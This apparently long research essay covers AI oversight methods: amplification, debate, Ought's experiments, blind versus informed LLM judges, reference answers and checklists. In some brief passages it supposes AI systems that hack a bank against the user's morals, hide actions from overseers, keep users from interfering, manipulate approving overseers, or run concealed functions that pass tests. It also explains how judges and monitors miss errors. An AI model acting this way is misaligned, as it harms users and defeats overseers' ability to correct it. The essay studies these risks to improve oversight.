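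Developers then train a new model to give the group's answer directly, without the splitting, a step called distillation. In the next round the overseer works with copies of the new model, each of which can do roughly what the whole group could. If every overseer asks ten questions and every imitation is perfect, the model from the sixth round is equivalent to a tree with a million workers in its bottom row.

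William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read whatever fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a small, finite set. It can't read other material but can pass it to its copies. For example, it might ask a copy for the main verb of the third sentence without having seen the sentence.

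Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe and 10³⁰ unsafe. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at a time under each limit.

| | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ordinary English | 10 | 38 |
| Words picked freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

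Ten words of ordinary English allow no more variety than two words picked freely, because each word of a normal sentence narrows down the next.

### What the limit protects against

Christiano wanted the limit as a defence against attacks, meaning messages that make an overseer stop cooperating, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. Copies can outvote a member that goes wrong by chance. If one copy in a million sabotages the work on any given day, a group of ten will almost never contain two saboteurs. But because the copies are identical, an argument that persuades one will persuade all ten. A corrupted copy can also spread the argument by including it in its own answers. Using more copies on a problem therefore gives an attack more chances to corrupt one.

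If every working attack takes more than ten words to express, an overseer that reads only ten at a time will never see one. People can also test short inputs in advance. Christiano estimated that one person trying a new query every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would get through two million. He thought some deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random trials. On those assumptions, a small team could check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack, which is where the figure of 10⁸ comes from. He was unsure where between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ attacks would start to appear.

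### Replacing the overseer with a table

Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could also show the human overseer every possible input once, write down the responses, and use the list from then on. At 30 seconds each, 100 million inputs would keep 400 people busy for a year, which is expensive but possible. The list could then replace the person, provided that each copy of the overseer starts fresh and its response depends only on the input in front of it. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

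Lookup tables can do a lot in combination, so this argument does not prove that the method cannot work. A table with 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, is enough to add numbers of any length. Ought, a non-profit that ran most of the experiments on this question, also built software that records how a person answers small questions and reuses the answers. Ought (2018) describes how its engineer Derek Elkins used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software could then use his recorded answers to evaluate every later expression without him. Since the lambda calculus can express any computation, a finite table of responses can in principle carry out any computation.

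But Elkins was following an abstract machine that computer scientists had already designed. The argument over low-bandwidth oversight is about tasks that nobody knows how to break down, unlike adding numbers or evaluating expressions.

### The knowledge that gets lost

People know many things they can use only when they see a whole problem. A translator reads a French sentence and an English one comes to mind, but the translator cannot write down the knowledge that produced it. If each worker sees only two or three words, no one can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this loss. He expected translations to get worse, and thought that after enough rounds the system might no longer know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped it could compensate by learning to use outside sources safely, including human translators.

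Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) argues that the same loss affects the knowledge needed for oversight itself. To help someone, an overseer has to work out what a request means and what the person would object to. People do this with a sense of other people that they can't fully put into words. An overseer that works in small pieces would take requests too literally and would often miss ambiguity, because noticing it also takes a good command of the language. Learning from outside sources poses the same problem, since taking them in large pieces exposes the system to attacks and taking them in small pieces misses much of what they teach.

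In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and having it hack into a bank, not knowing that this was against the user's morals. Christiano replied that a competent system would probably avoid this, and that if it didn't, it would have made a mistake rather than betrayed the user. He mainly wanted to rule out an AI that hid the hacking so that the user could not correct it. This is a reasonable way to divide up the problem of building a trustworthy AI, but it helps less when an overseer has to catch errors, because a well-meaning judge that misreads an output can still approve a bad one.

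Saunders suggested that AI researchers could train the overseers to spot ambiguities. Wei Dai objected that people who followed such training one small input at a time would be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, and asked why one should not program the algorithm into a computer instead. Christiano gave two reasons. The algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, in which case amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation. A person can also respond to even a short input in more ways than a programmer could write down. He considered the first reason more important, and it doesn't require a human overseer. He put the chance that the method would take this form, if it worked at all, at about 50%. Saunders had reached a similar view, that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI learns that instead of learning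 to reason from people.

### From a cat to a pixel

Recognising a picture is Christiano's best example of a task that can still be done when it is split into small steps. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge cannot see.

1. One debater says that the picture shows a cat, because the animal has pointed ears. The other says it is a dog and denies that the ears are pointed.
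2. The first debater says that two lines, meeting at about 60 degrees, separate the left ear from the background. The other denies that there is an edge where one of these lines should be.
3. The first debater says that the pixels on one side of the line are dark and those on the other side light. The other disputes one of the pixels.
4. The judge looks at that pixel.

Christiano found that the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification would run the same steps in reverse. Workers at the bottom report the brightness of single pixels, others combine these reports into edges and then ears, and the worker at the top hears only that the animal has pointed ears and other features of a cat. OpenAI tested a simpler form of the debate game, in which the debaters take turns revealing single pixels and the judge guesses what the image shows.

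The method works as long as the disagreement is about what is in the picture. Suppose the second debater concedes the pointed ears but says that many dogs have them too. No pixel settles that, so somebody has to know about dogs. A pale pixel also looks the same whether it belongs to a whisker or to light reflecting off the fur. Photographs of two people who look alike are harder still, because most of us can tell such people apart without being able to say how, which leaves no first claim to break down.

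### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a deeper objection. Christiano had described to him a system of workers who each live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, and none of whom is aware of the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. He argued roughly as follows.

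1. An agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands.
2. A large group of limited agents can carry out reasoning that none of its members understands.
3. The members' good intentions cannot guide that reasoning.
4. So their good intentions are no reason to trust the group, unless some further assumption connects the two.

Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky assumed that the whole room does understand Chinese, and worried about the man inside. If the room orders a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order, because he can't tell which symbols are about food. Similarly, kind and honest people could operate the parts of a computer that was doing something terrible. Letting them depart from the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

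Yudkowsky's example for the second premise was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and it goes faster if the method takes into account how the slope of the error changes as the numbers change. The Hessian is the table of these changes in slope. For a network with a million adjustable numbers it would have a trillion entries, so the method uses the information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know arithmetic in the morning, have learned algebra by the evening, and are then replaced, and he asked how they could invent such a method. A second derivative can be explained to them as acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for them to use it in a design. If the group did invent it, the workers would have been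 running a larger program that they did not understand, and they could not have told whether it served a good purpose.

Christiano himself wrote, in a discussion with Wei Dai, that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", where "aligned" means trying to do what people want. He gave an example of how this could happen by accident. A worker deciding what to do for a user might ask one copy of itself what the user values and another which action best serves those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the first answer will be slightly wrong, and the second copy will look for the action that best serves the wrong values. That action may include keeping the user from interfering. Christiano suggested instead asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for checking with the user. A worker has to know something about AI safety to see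 why the two versions differ.

The first premise is too strong. The kernel of a proof checker gives right verdicts without understanding, because a proof is valid if every step is valid. This property is an example of the further assumption that Yudkowsky asked for. Nobody has shown that good intentions carry over from the steps to the whole in the same way, and in a bureaucracy the workers invent the steps as they go. If experts write the steps beforehand, the workers are again Wei Dai's transistors, and the verdicts are as good as the experts' procedure.

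An overseer also has an easier job than the workers in Yudkowsky's example, because it only has to check an invention. Workers who could never have thought of Hessian-free optimisation could train ten networks with it and ten without, and compare the errors. But such a test can miss anything it doesn't measure. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Anyone can confirm that the program solves the cube, but confirming that it does nothing else is much harder.

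### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought a system goes wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever action scores highest on some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search of this kind, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. He denied assuming that a system of well-meaning agents must itself be well-meaning. Yudkowsky answered that a capable system trained to win the approval of ordinary people with a day to think would learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could end up running a harmful search, and that the method would then have failed. Both men accepted that the group needs some protection beyond its members' good intentions, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to provide.

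Christiano thought his dispute with Yudkowsky over Hessian-free optimisation came down to whether people can break hard thinking into small parts. He considered this an empirical question and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. He believed that even if each person had little time, enough of them working in sequence would eventually reach good enough answers.

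Christiano's answer to the Rubik's Cube program was informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines both the model's output and how the model arrived at it. This overseer would be a group of copies from the previous round of amplification. It could, for example, share some internal parts with the model so that it can explain what the model is doing. It might then notice that part of the program's design has nothing to do with cubes. Christiano called this a hard problem and said that proof that it was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

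Informed oversight would fill the gap that Yudkowsky pointed out, but it depends on the same kind of group. If no worker understands the program, the group can recognise the hidden signals only by splitting up that job too. Each round also needs the previous one to have produced a trustworthy group. Whether this is encouraging therefore depends on whether the reader already thinks that small pieces can add up to understanding, which was the original difficulty.

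### Experiments with people

In 2018, Ought began testing whether people could split up hard questions. In one set of experiments, groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Many of the participants came from AI research organisations. Each participant saw one piece of a question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few in the one-hour sessions. Ought judged the approach "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Because the time pressure made participants frantic, it decided to limit how much they could read instead of how long they had.

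In a second set of experiments, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes and then handed notes and code to the next. By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours on 40 problems, solving four. The longest relay had 41 players, and a one-line bug in the code survived to the end because nobody could spare ten minutes to find it. The experiment had no proper comparison group, and some of the players could not have solved the problems alone either.

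In 2019 Ought switched from doing tasks in pieces to checking answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that a check can serve as a reward in training. In Ought's setup, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions. A new judge chose between the experts' answers to each question in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the text said and where it said it.

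Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. Participants did not develop good strategies just by playing, and even skilled ones made careless mistakes that let the dishonest expert win. The trees of questions also grew very large. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without producing a verdict. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as the debate protocols do.

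### Checking film reviews one step at a time

The most informative experiment, Ought (2020), came last. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step did.

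| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 54% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 64% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

The filter in the last row looks strict but useful, with one false pass among 25 false claims, partly because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each row, to keep false passes rare. In the last row, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. Under another plausible rule, which required about three-quarters of the judges to put the chance above 50%, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and on average leaned towards believing it, even when it was false. The experiment also could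 not show that subclaims worked any better than quotations alone. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited this kind of argument.

Most true claims failed even though the arguments were short, averaging 4.2 steps. If the steps passed or failed independently, an 81% pass rate per step would be enough to produce this result. Longer arguments would fail more often. Ought hoped to reach trees five levels deep, which would have about 150 steps if they branched at the same rate. Even if judges passed 99% of the sound steps, a rule requiring every step to pass would reject nearly four in five true claims.

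A later experiment shows the same effect when a language model is doing a task rather than checking one. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets and had it either answer at once or work in steps.

| Levels of nesting | Correct in steps | Correct at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting the problems helped at every level, and proportionally more on the harder ones. But accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. GPT-3 dates from 2020. Newer models make far fewer errors at each step, so they can work through longer chains before reaching the same total error.

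More accurate judges would not have removed all the false passes in the film experiment. Ought examined the nine under the second pass rule and found that in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. Remarks scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no short quotation would have shown this, so each judge could answer correctly on the evidence provided and still help to pass a false claim.

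In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. No subclaim gave the politics as the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see this gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review described what the argument had left out. Ought suggested letting that expert make claims too, but had not yet tried it.

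## What does the judge need to be shown?

When judges in Ought's film-review experiment accepted a false claim, it was usually because they had never seen the evidence against it. A much abler judge with the same quotations might have made the same mistake, even though it can look like a lack of understanding. Before concluding that a judge is too weak for a task, one has to ask whether anyone could have reached the right verdict from what the judge saw.

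*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A language-model judge read this reply three times and found nothing wrong with it, since it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the reply. The first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. The judge had gained no expertise in building, but it could now compare the reply with the passages.

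Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, call a judge "blind" if it sees an output without the material that the output had to respect, and "informed" if it sees both. The material may be a source document, retrieved passages or the user's instructions. (Some debate experiments fall in between and give the judge a limited number of fact-checks.)

### Sensing an error or its cause

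The theory behind this distinction comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, gave a general account of regulators in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, keeps some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses a cow to explain two kinds of regulation. When the cow's blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is error-controlled regulation, because the temperature has to fall before the body responds. But when icy air blows on the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood cools, so its temperature rises without falling first. This is cause-controlled regulation. It can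 in principle be perfect, while error-controlled regulation cannot, because it needs errors to act on.

Kumar and colleagues class the blind judge as error-controlled because it sees only the outcome. This overstates what the judge can detect. Cold eventually shows up in the cow's blood, but the reply about the house reads the same whether or not the passages mention a price, so the judge may never see the error.

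Ashby used a game to work out how much a regulator has to be able to do. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of the table below. The regulator sees the row, picks a column, and wins if the cell where they meet contains an *a*.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

The regulator always wins if it answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ it has no winning answer to 3. If it has all three responses but cannot see the row, it can only guess, and wins a third of the time if the rows are equally likely. More generally, in a table where no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with three responses to nine disturbances must let through at least three (9/3) different outcomes. Only a greater variety of responses can reduce that number. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

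A judge that accepts or rejects needs only two responses, because many cases share a verdict, but it must tell apart cases that need different verdicts. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of Ashby's principle, explains that a regulator that reacts the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results. The reply about the house is right if the passages say nothing about cost and wrong if they give a price. A blind judge reads the same words in both cases, so either verdict will be wrong in one of them. Greater ability helps only if the judge can guess what the passages probably contained.

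### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby's proof supports a weaker claim than their paper's title, which suggests that a good overseer has to understand what it oversees. The proof measures a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable.

The game illustrates the first. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between α and β whenever the disturbance picks row 1, and otherwise plays correctly. If the rows are equally likely, the outcome is *a* five times in six and *b* once in six, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always answers 1 with β, the outcome is always *a* and the entropy is zero. Whenever a random choice leads to different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more likely outcome, so the most successful regulators never randomise in this way.

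In the second step, two responses to the same case lead to the same outcome, so choosing between them at random is harmless but needlessly complicated. The simplest of the most successful regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same case.

In the proof, a "model" is just this fixed assignment of responses to cases. It groups the cases by response, and any number of cases can share a group if they do not need different responses. For the reply about the house, two groups are enough, one for passages that give a cost and one for passages that do not.

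A rule table can satisfy this definition, as the regulator's three rules for winning Ashby's game do. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) points out that in some set-ups even a regulator that gives the same response to everything qualifies, although few people would call it a model of anything. The measure of success is also odd. It rewards predictable outcomes, so a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F does well, and a checker whose verdicts are always wrong does as well as one whose verdicts are always right. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

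The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, as John Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A blind judge does not meet this assumption. Wentworth shows that a regulator does need a model in the ordinary sense when it receives some information early, has to store as little of it as possible, and only later learns which of many different decisions it has to make. Since it could not know which facts would matter, its summary has to preserve everything relevant to any of the decisions. The smallest such summary amounts to the probabilities that the regulator should give to the possible states of the system.

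This suggests that a table of cases and responses may be enough if the checklist's author knows in advance which questions will decide the verdict. But a reviewer who reads a contract once and then has to answer unforeseen questions about it from memory needs something closer to understanding.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues tested how much the evidence matters by keeping the judge and its instructions the same and changing only the evidence it was given. In one test, three language models judged whether documents supported each of 1,100 claims. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

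| | Balanced accuracy, worst judge | Balanced accuracy, best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Claim and document | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by almost 19 percentage points. This is partly built into the task, since nobody can reliably say whether a document supports a claim without reading it. More surprisingly, the more capable models gained little from what they already knew. The test also resembles common practice, since general-purpose judges usually see the user's prompt and the answer, and standard templates leave no room for the policy the model had to follow or the tools it used.

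In some tasks, though, the judge had the evidence but could not make good use of it. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. When the judge checked translations from English into another language, seeing the English sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the English sentence drew the judge's attention to shifts of meaning in a language it reads less well. Lack of understanding explains these failures better than lack of evidence.

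Adding text that merely looks relevant can also make a judge worse. In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given no document found 61% of the errors that human annotators had marked and flagged 12.4 false errors per error-free answer. When given a document that belonged to a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, but only because it flagged more of everything, and the false errors it flagged rose to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right document, it found 92% of the marked errors and flagged 7.5 false ones.

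The judge found 90.8% of the errors when shown only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, compared with 92.7% when shown the whole source. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge saw the whole source, requiring it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint lowered false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88. The three-sentence result is encouraging for schemes that show each judge a small piece of a task, but it depends on the evidence being in a few sentences close to the claim. The remarks that would have corrected Ought's judges, by contrast, were scattered across a whole review.

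The share of errors found in these question-answering tests depends on the rule for deciding whether a complaint has identified an error. Kumar and colleagues had a small language model decide, and no person checked its decisions. By this method, in one larger sample, the blind judge found 65% of errors and the informed judge, which was shown the source, found 91%. Under a stricter rule, which gave credit for quoting the faulty words, the blind judge scored 95% and the informed judge 92%. The blind judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotations usually included the error, whether or not it had identified what was wrong. The test on 1,100 claims avoids this problem because human annotators had labelled each claim as supported or not.

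### A checker that writes nothing

If evidence matters so much, a simple program with the right document might do as well as a language model. Kumar and colleagues tested a program built on an entailment model, a small neural network that estimates whether one statement follows from another but cannot produce text or explanations. The program splits an answer into claims and uses the network to compare them with sentences from the source and with the requirements of the task. It records the results as a graph, a set of points joined by links such as "supports" and "conflicts with", then uses fixed rules to search the graph for patterns that indicate an error.

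On 390 answers based on supplied documents or data, the program found 92.7% of the marked errors and the informed language model found 91.5%. The program also made fewer false complaints, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5. The entailment model by itself, used for simple comparisons between claims and source, found only 64% of the errors and was often confident that the source supported a false claim. The improvement came from the graph and the rules that people had designed for reading it.

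The program failed on summaries, which restate their sources in different words. In one test it flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. Its entailment model tended to classify paraphrases as unsupported. A checker with little understanding can therefore do well when the output stays close to the wording of its source, but recognising a paraphrase requires understanding what the words mean.

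### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

A wrong complaint does more damage if the model acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models write answers, then revise them after receiving a judge's report. The tasks were factual questions, arithmetic problems, and instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length and format. They then scored the revised answers automatically, without a judge.

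| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After being told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After an error-free report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the rest were side effects of other edits. Over repeated rounds on a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%.

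This was a harsh test, because the blind judge saw the answer but not the user's instructions. In a more realistic version, it saw the request but not the detailed requirements, as if the developer had put them in separate instructions to the model. Revising answers based on its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On the factual questions, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the source, revising with its report did about as much damage as revising without one.

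In the arithmetic results, showing the judge the whole problem was not enough to ensure that its reports helped. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the informed judge, the reports led the model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, the share of correct solutions rose by 5.7 points. Both judges had the same evidence, so the difference came from their ability to use it.

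Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the numerical thresholds they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they drew from Ashby's theory failed, including every attempt to predict results on individual items from measures of information. They used Ashby's ideas to help decide what to test, but the evidence for their conclusions comes from the experiments. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they were written.

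### Where a reference answer helps

Many developers already have a good answer to each test question and show it to the judge as a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 language models less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote most of the references. The models chose the better of two outputs, and a choice counted as correct if it matched that of human annotators. Average accuracy rose from about 72% with an ordinary prompt to 79% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it.

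| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral NeMo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

The weaker judges gained most, but not all of the gain came from the reference. Llama 3 8B improved by 17.4 points, 12.2 of them from better instructions alone. Instructions also affect how well judges use references. An older prompt with the same GPT-4o references, but little guidance on how to use them, averaged only 74%.

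These references came from a model that was better than the judges. No stronger model can supply them when the one being overseen is the most capable available. People can write some, and Shi and colleagues found that human-edited references also helped the strongest judges on one difficult set of questions. Relying on people is practical for a fixed test, where each reference can be reused for every model, but much less so for a filter on everyday use, where each new question would need a new reference. A judge may also override a good reference when it disagrees with it.

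### Where a reference answer misleads

A reference can do harm when a question has many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find false sentences in news summaries. They gave the judge the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both, or neither.

| Shown with the summary | False sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
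| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

The reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. For example, an article might report that a storm closed a port and injured three people, while the reference mentions only the port. If a new summary mentions the injuries, a judge comparing it with the reference finds no support for them and flags the sentence, even though the article supports it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

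The reference helped on factual questions with one right answer. Balanced accuracy was 64.5% when the judge saw only the question and the answer, 85.2% when it also saw the source, and 91.9% when it saw the reference instead. The comparison favours the reference somewhat, because a correct answer usually repeats it almost word for word.

Shi and colleagues, however, found that references also helped with open-ended tasks, including summaries. The results probably differ because the judges were asked different questions. Shi and colleagues asked which output followed an instruction better, and a reference helps with that by giving an example of a good response. Kumar and colleagues asked which sentences were false, which is harder to check against a reference because it doesn't contain all the facts. When Shi and colleagues used their judges to train two models, references helped most with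 coding and mathematics, and one of the models gained less on creative tasks.

### The judge's own answer as a reference

If no reference answer is available, the judge can answer the question first and compare the output with its own answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges on tasks that included exam questions, arithmetic and writing. Without a reference, most of the judges accepted too many answers. Whether a judge could answer a question was also only weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly. After controlling for whether that answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

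Judging therefore depended much more on being able to do the task, which helped the more capable judges and hurt the others. On a broad set of exam questions, the method improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. A judge that gets a question wrong may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match its own.

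Something similar may happen even when nobody asks the judge for an answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a blind judge rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. They think the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer and compare the given answer with that, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

A weak judge's own answers are least reliable on the questions where it most needs a reference answer. If the judge shares a misconception with the model, their answers will match and the judge will accept the wrong answer.

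## When does a checklist catch errors?

A judge that can't work out the right answer may still be able to tell whether an output contains the items on a checklist. The checklist's author decides in advance what a good output needs, and the judge answers one narrow question at a time. The author therefore supplies much of the understanding that the judge lacks, and if the author gets the standard wrong, many of the verdicts will be wrong too.

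### From written checks to a verdict

Someone writes the checks, a judge answers each one for a particular output, and a rule combines the answers into a verdict or score.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe TICK, a 2024 method in which a language model writes the checks from the user's instruction. If a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a ten-year-old in under 100 words, the checks might be whether the reply explains photosynthesis, whether a ten-year-old could follow it, and whether it is under 100 words. For OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote the criteria instead, producing 48,562 for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

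HealthBench combines the answers by adding up points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for the criteria a reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the criteria give 10 points for advising urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age, and −8 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that does all three scores 7 out of 15, or 47%.

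Under all-must-pass, the same reply would fail because of the aspirin. That is sensible for a dangerous error, but the rule also lets any single mistaken check reject a good output. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, and these mistakes are independent, about 60% of correct outputs pass (0.95¹⁰). With twenty such checks, about 36% pass. If the mistakes are not independent, the pass rate for ten checks could be anywhere from 50%, when each check fails different correct outputs, to 95%, when they all fail the same ones. Each check passes 95% of correct outputs in all these cases, so reviewing the checks one by one would not reveal how many correct outputs the whole checklist rejects.

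Allowing one "no" would raise the 60% to 91%, but it would also pass every flawed output that only one check catches.

### Security reports with planted flaws

*PReMISE* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing rubrics, treats one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how much two such evaluators can differ. They invented 12 company cloud systems and wrote an inventory of each one's settings, which included two security problems. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and logging was off, so the company had no record of who had read them.

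For each system, Asgari and colleagues prepared two correct security reports and four flawed ones. One left out a problem, one included a problem that didn't exist, one placed a problem on the wrong part of the system, and one exaggerated the consequences. The judge always had the inventory, which contained the evidence it needed.

One set had six hand-written checks for each system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a second set of twelve from the inventory alone. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, applied both sets in three formats.

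| Format | Correct reports passed, hand-written checks | Correct reports passed, model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| All checks in one paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

The hand-written and model-written checklists both caught every flawed report in every format, but the model-written ones also rejected nearly every correct report. Changing the judge made little difference. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet or Opus as the judge, the hand-written checklists passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports, and the model-written ones passed between 0% and 4.2%. All the judges were Claude models, so the experiment can't show how much a judge from another company would have changed the results.

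Nearly all the model-written checks that correct reports failed required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to make the payroll folder private. A manager might want that advice, and nobody had told Opus it was optional. The person who wrote the other checks by hand knew which problems the researchers had planted, so the results don't fairly compare human and model authors. They do show that a competent judge will apply an unsuitable standard almost as consistently as a suitable one.

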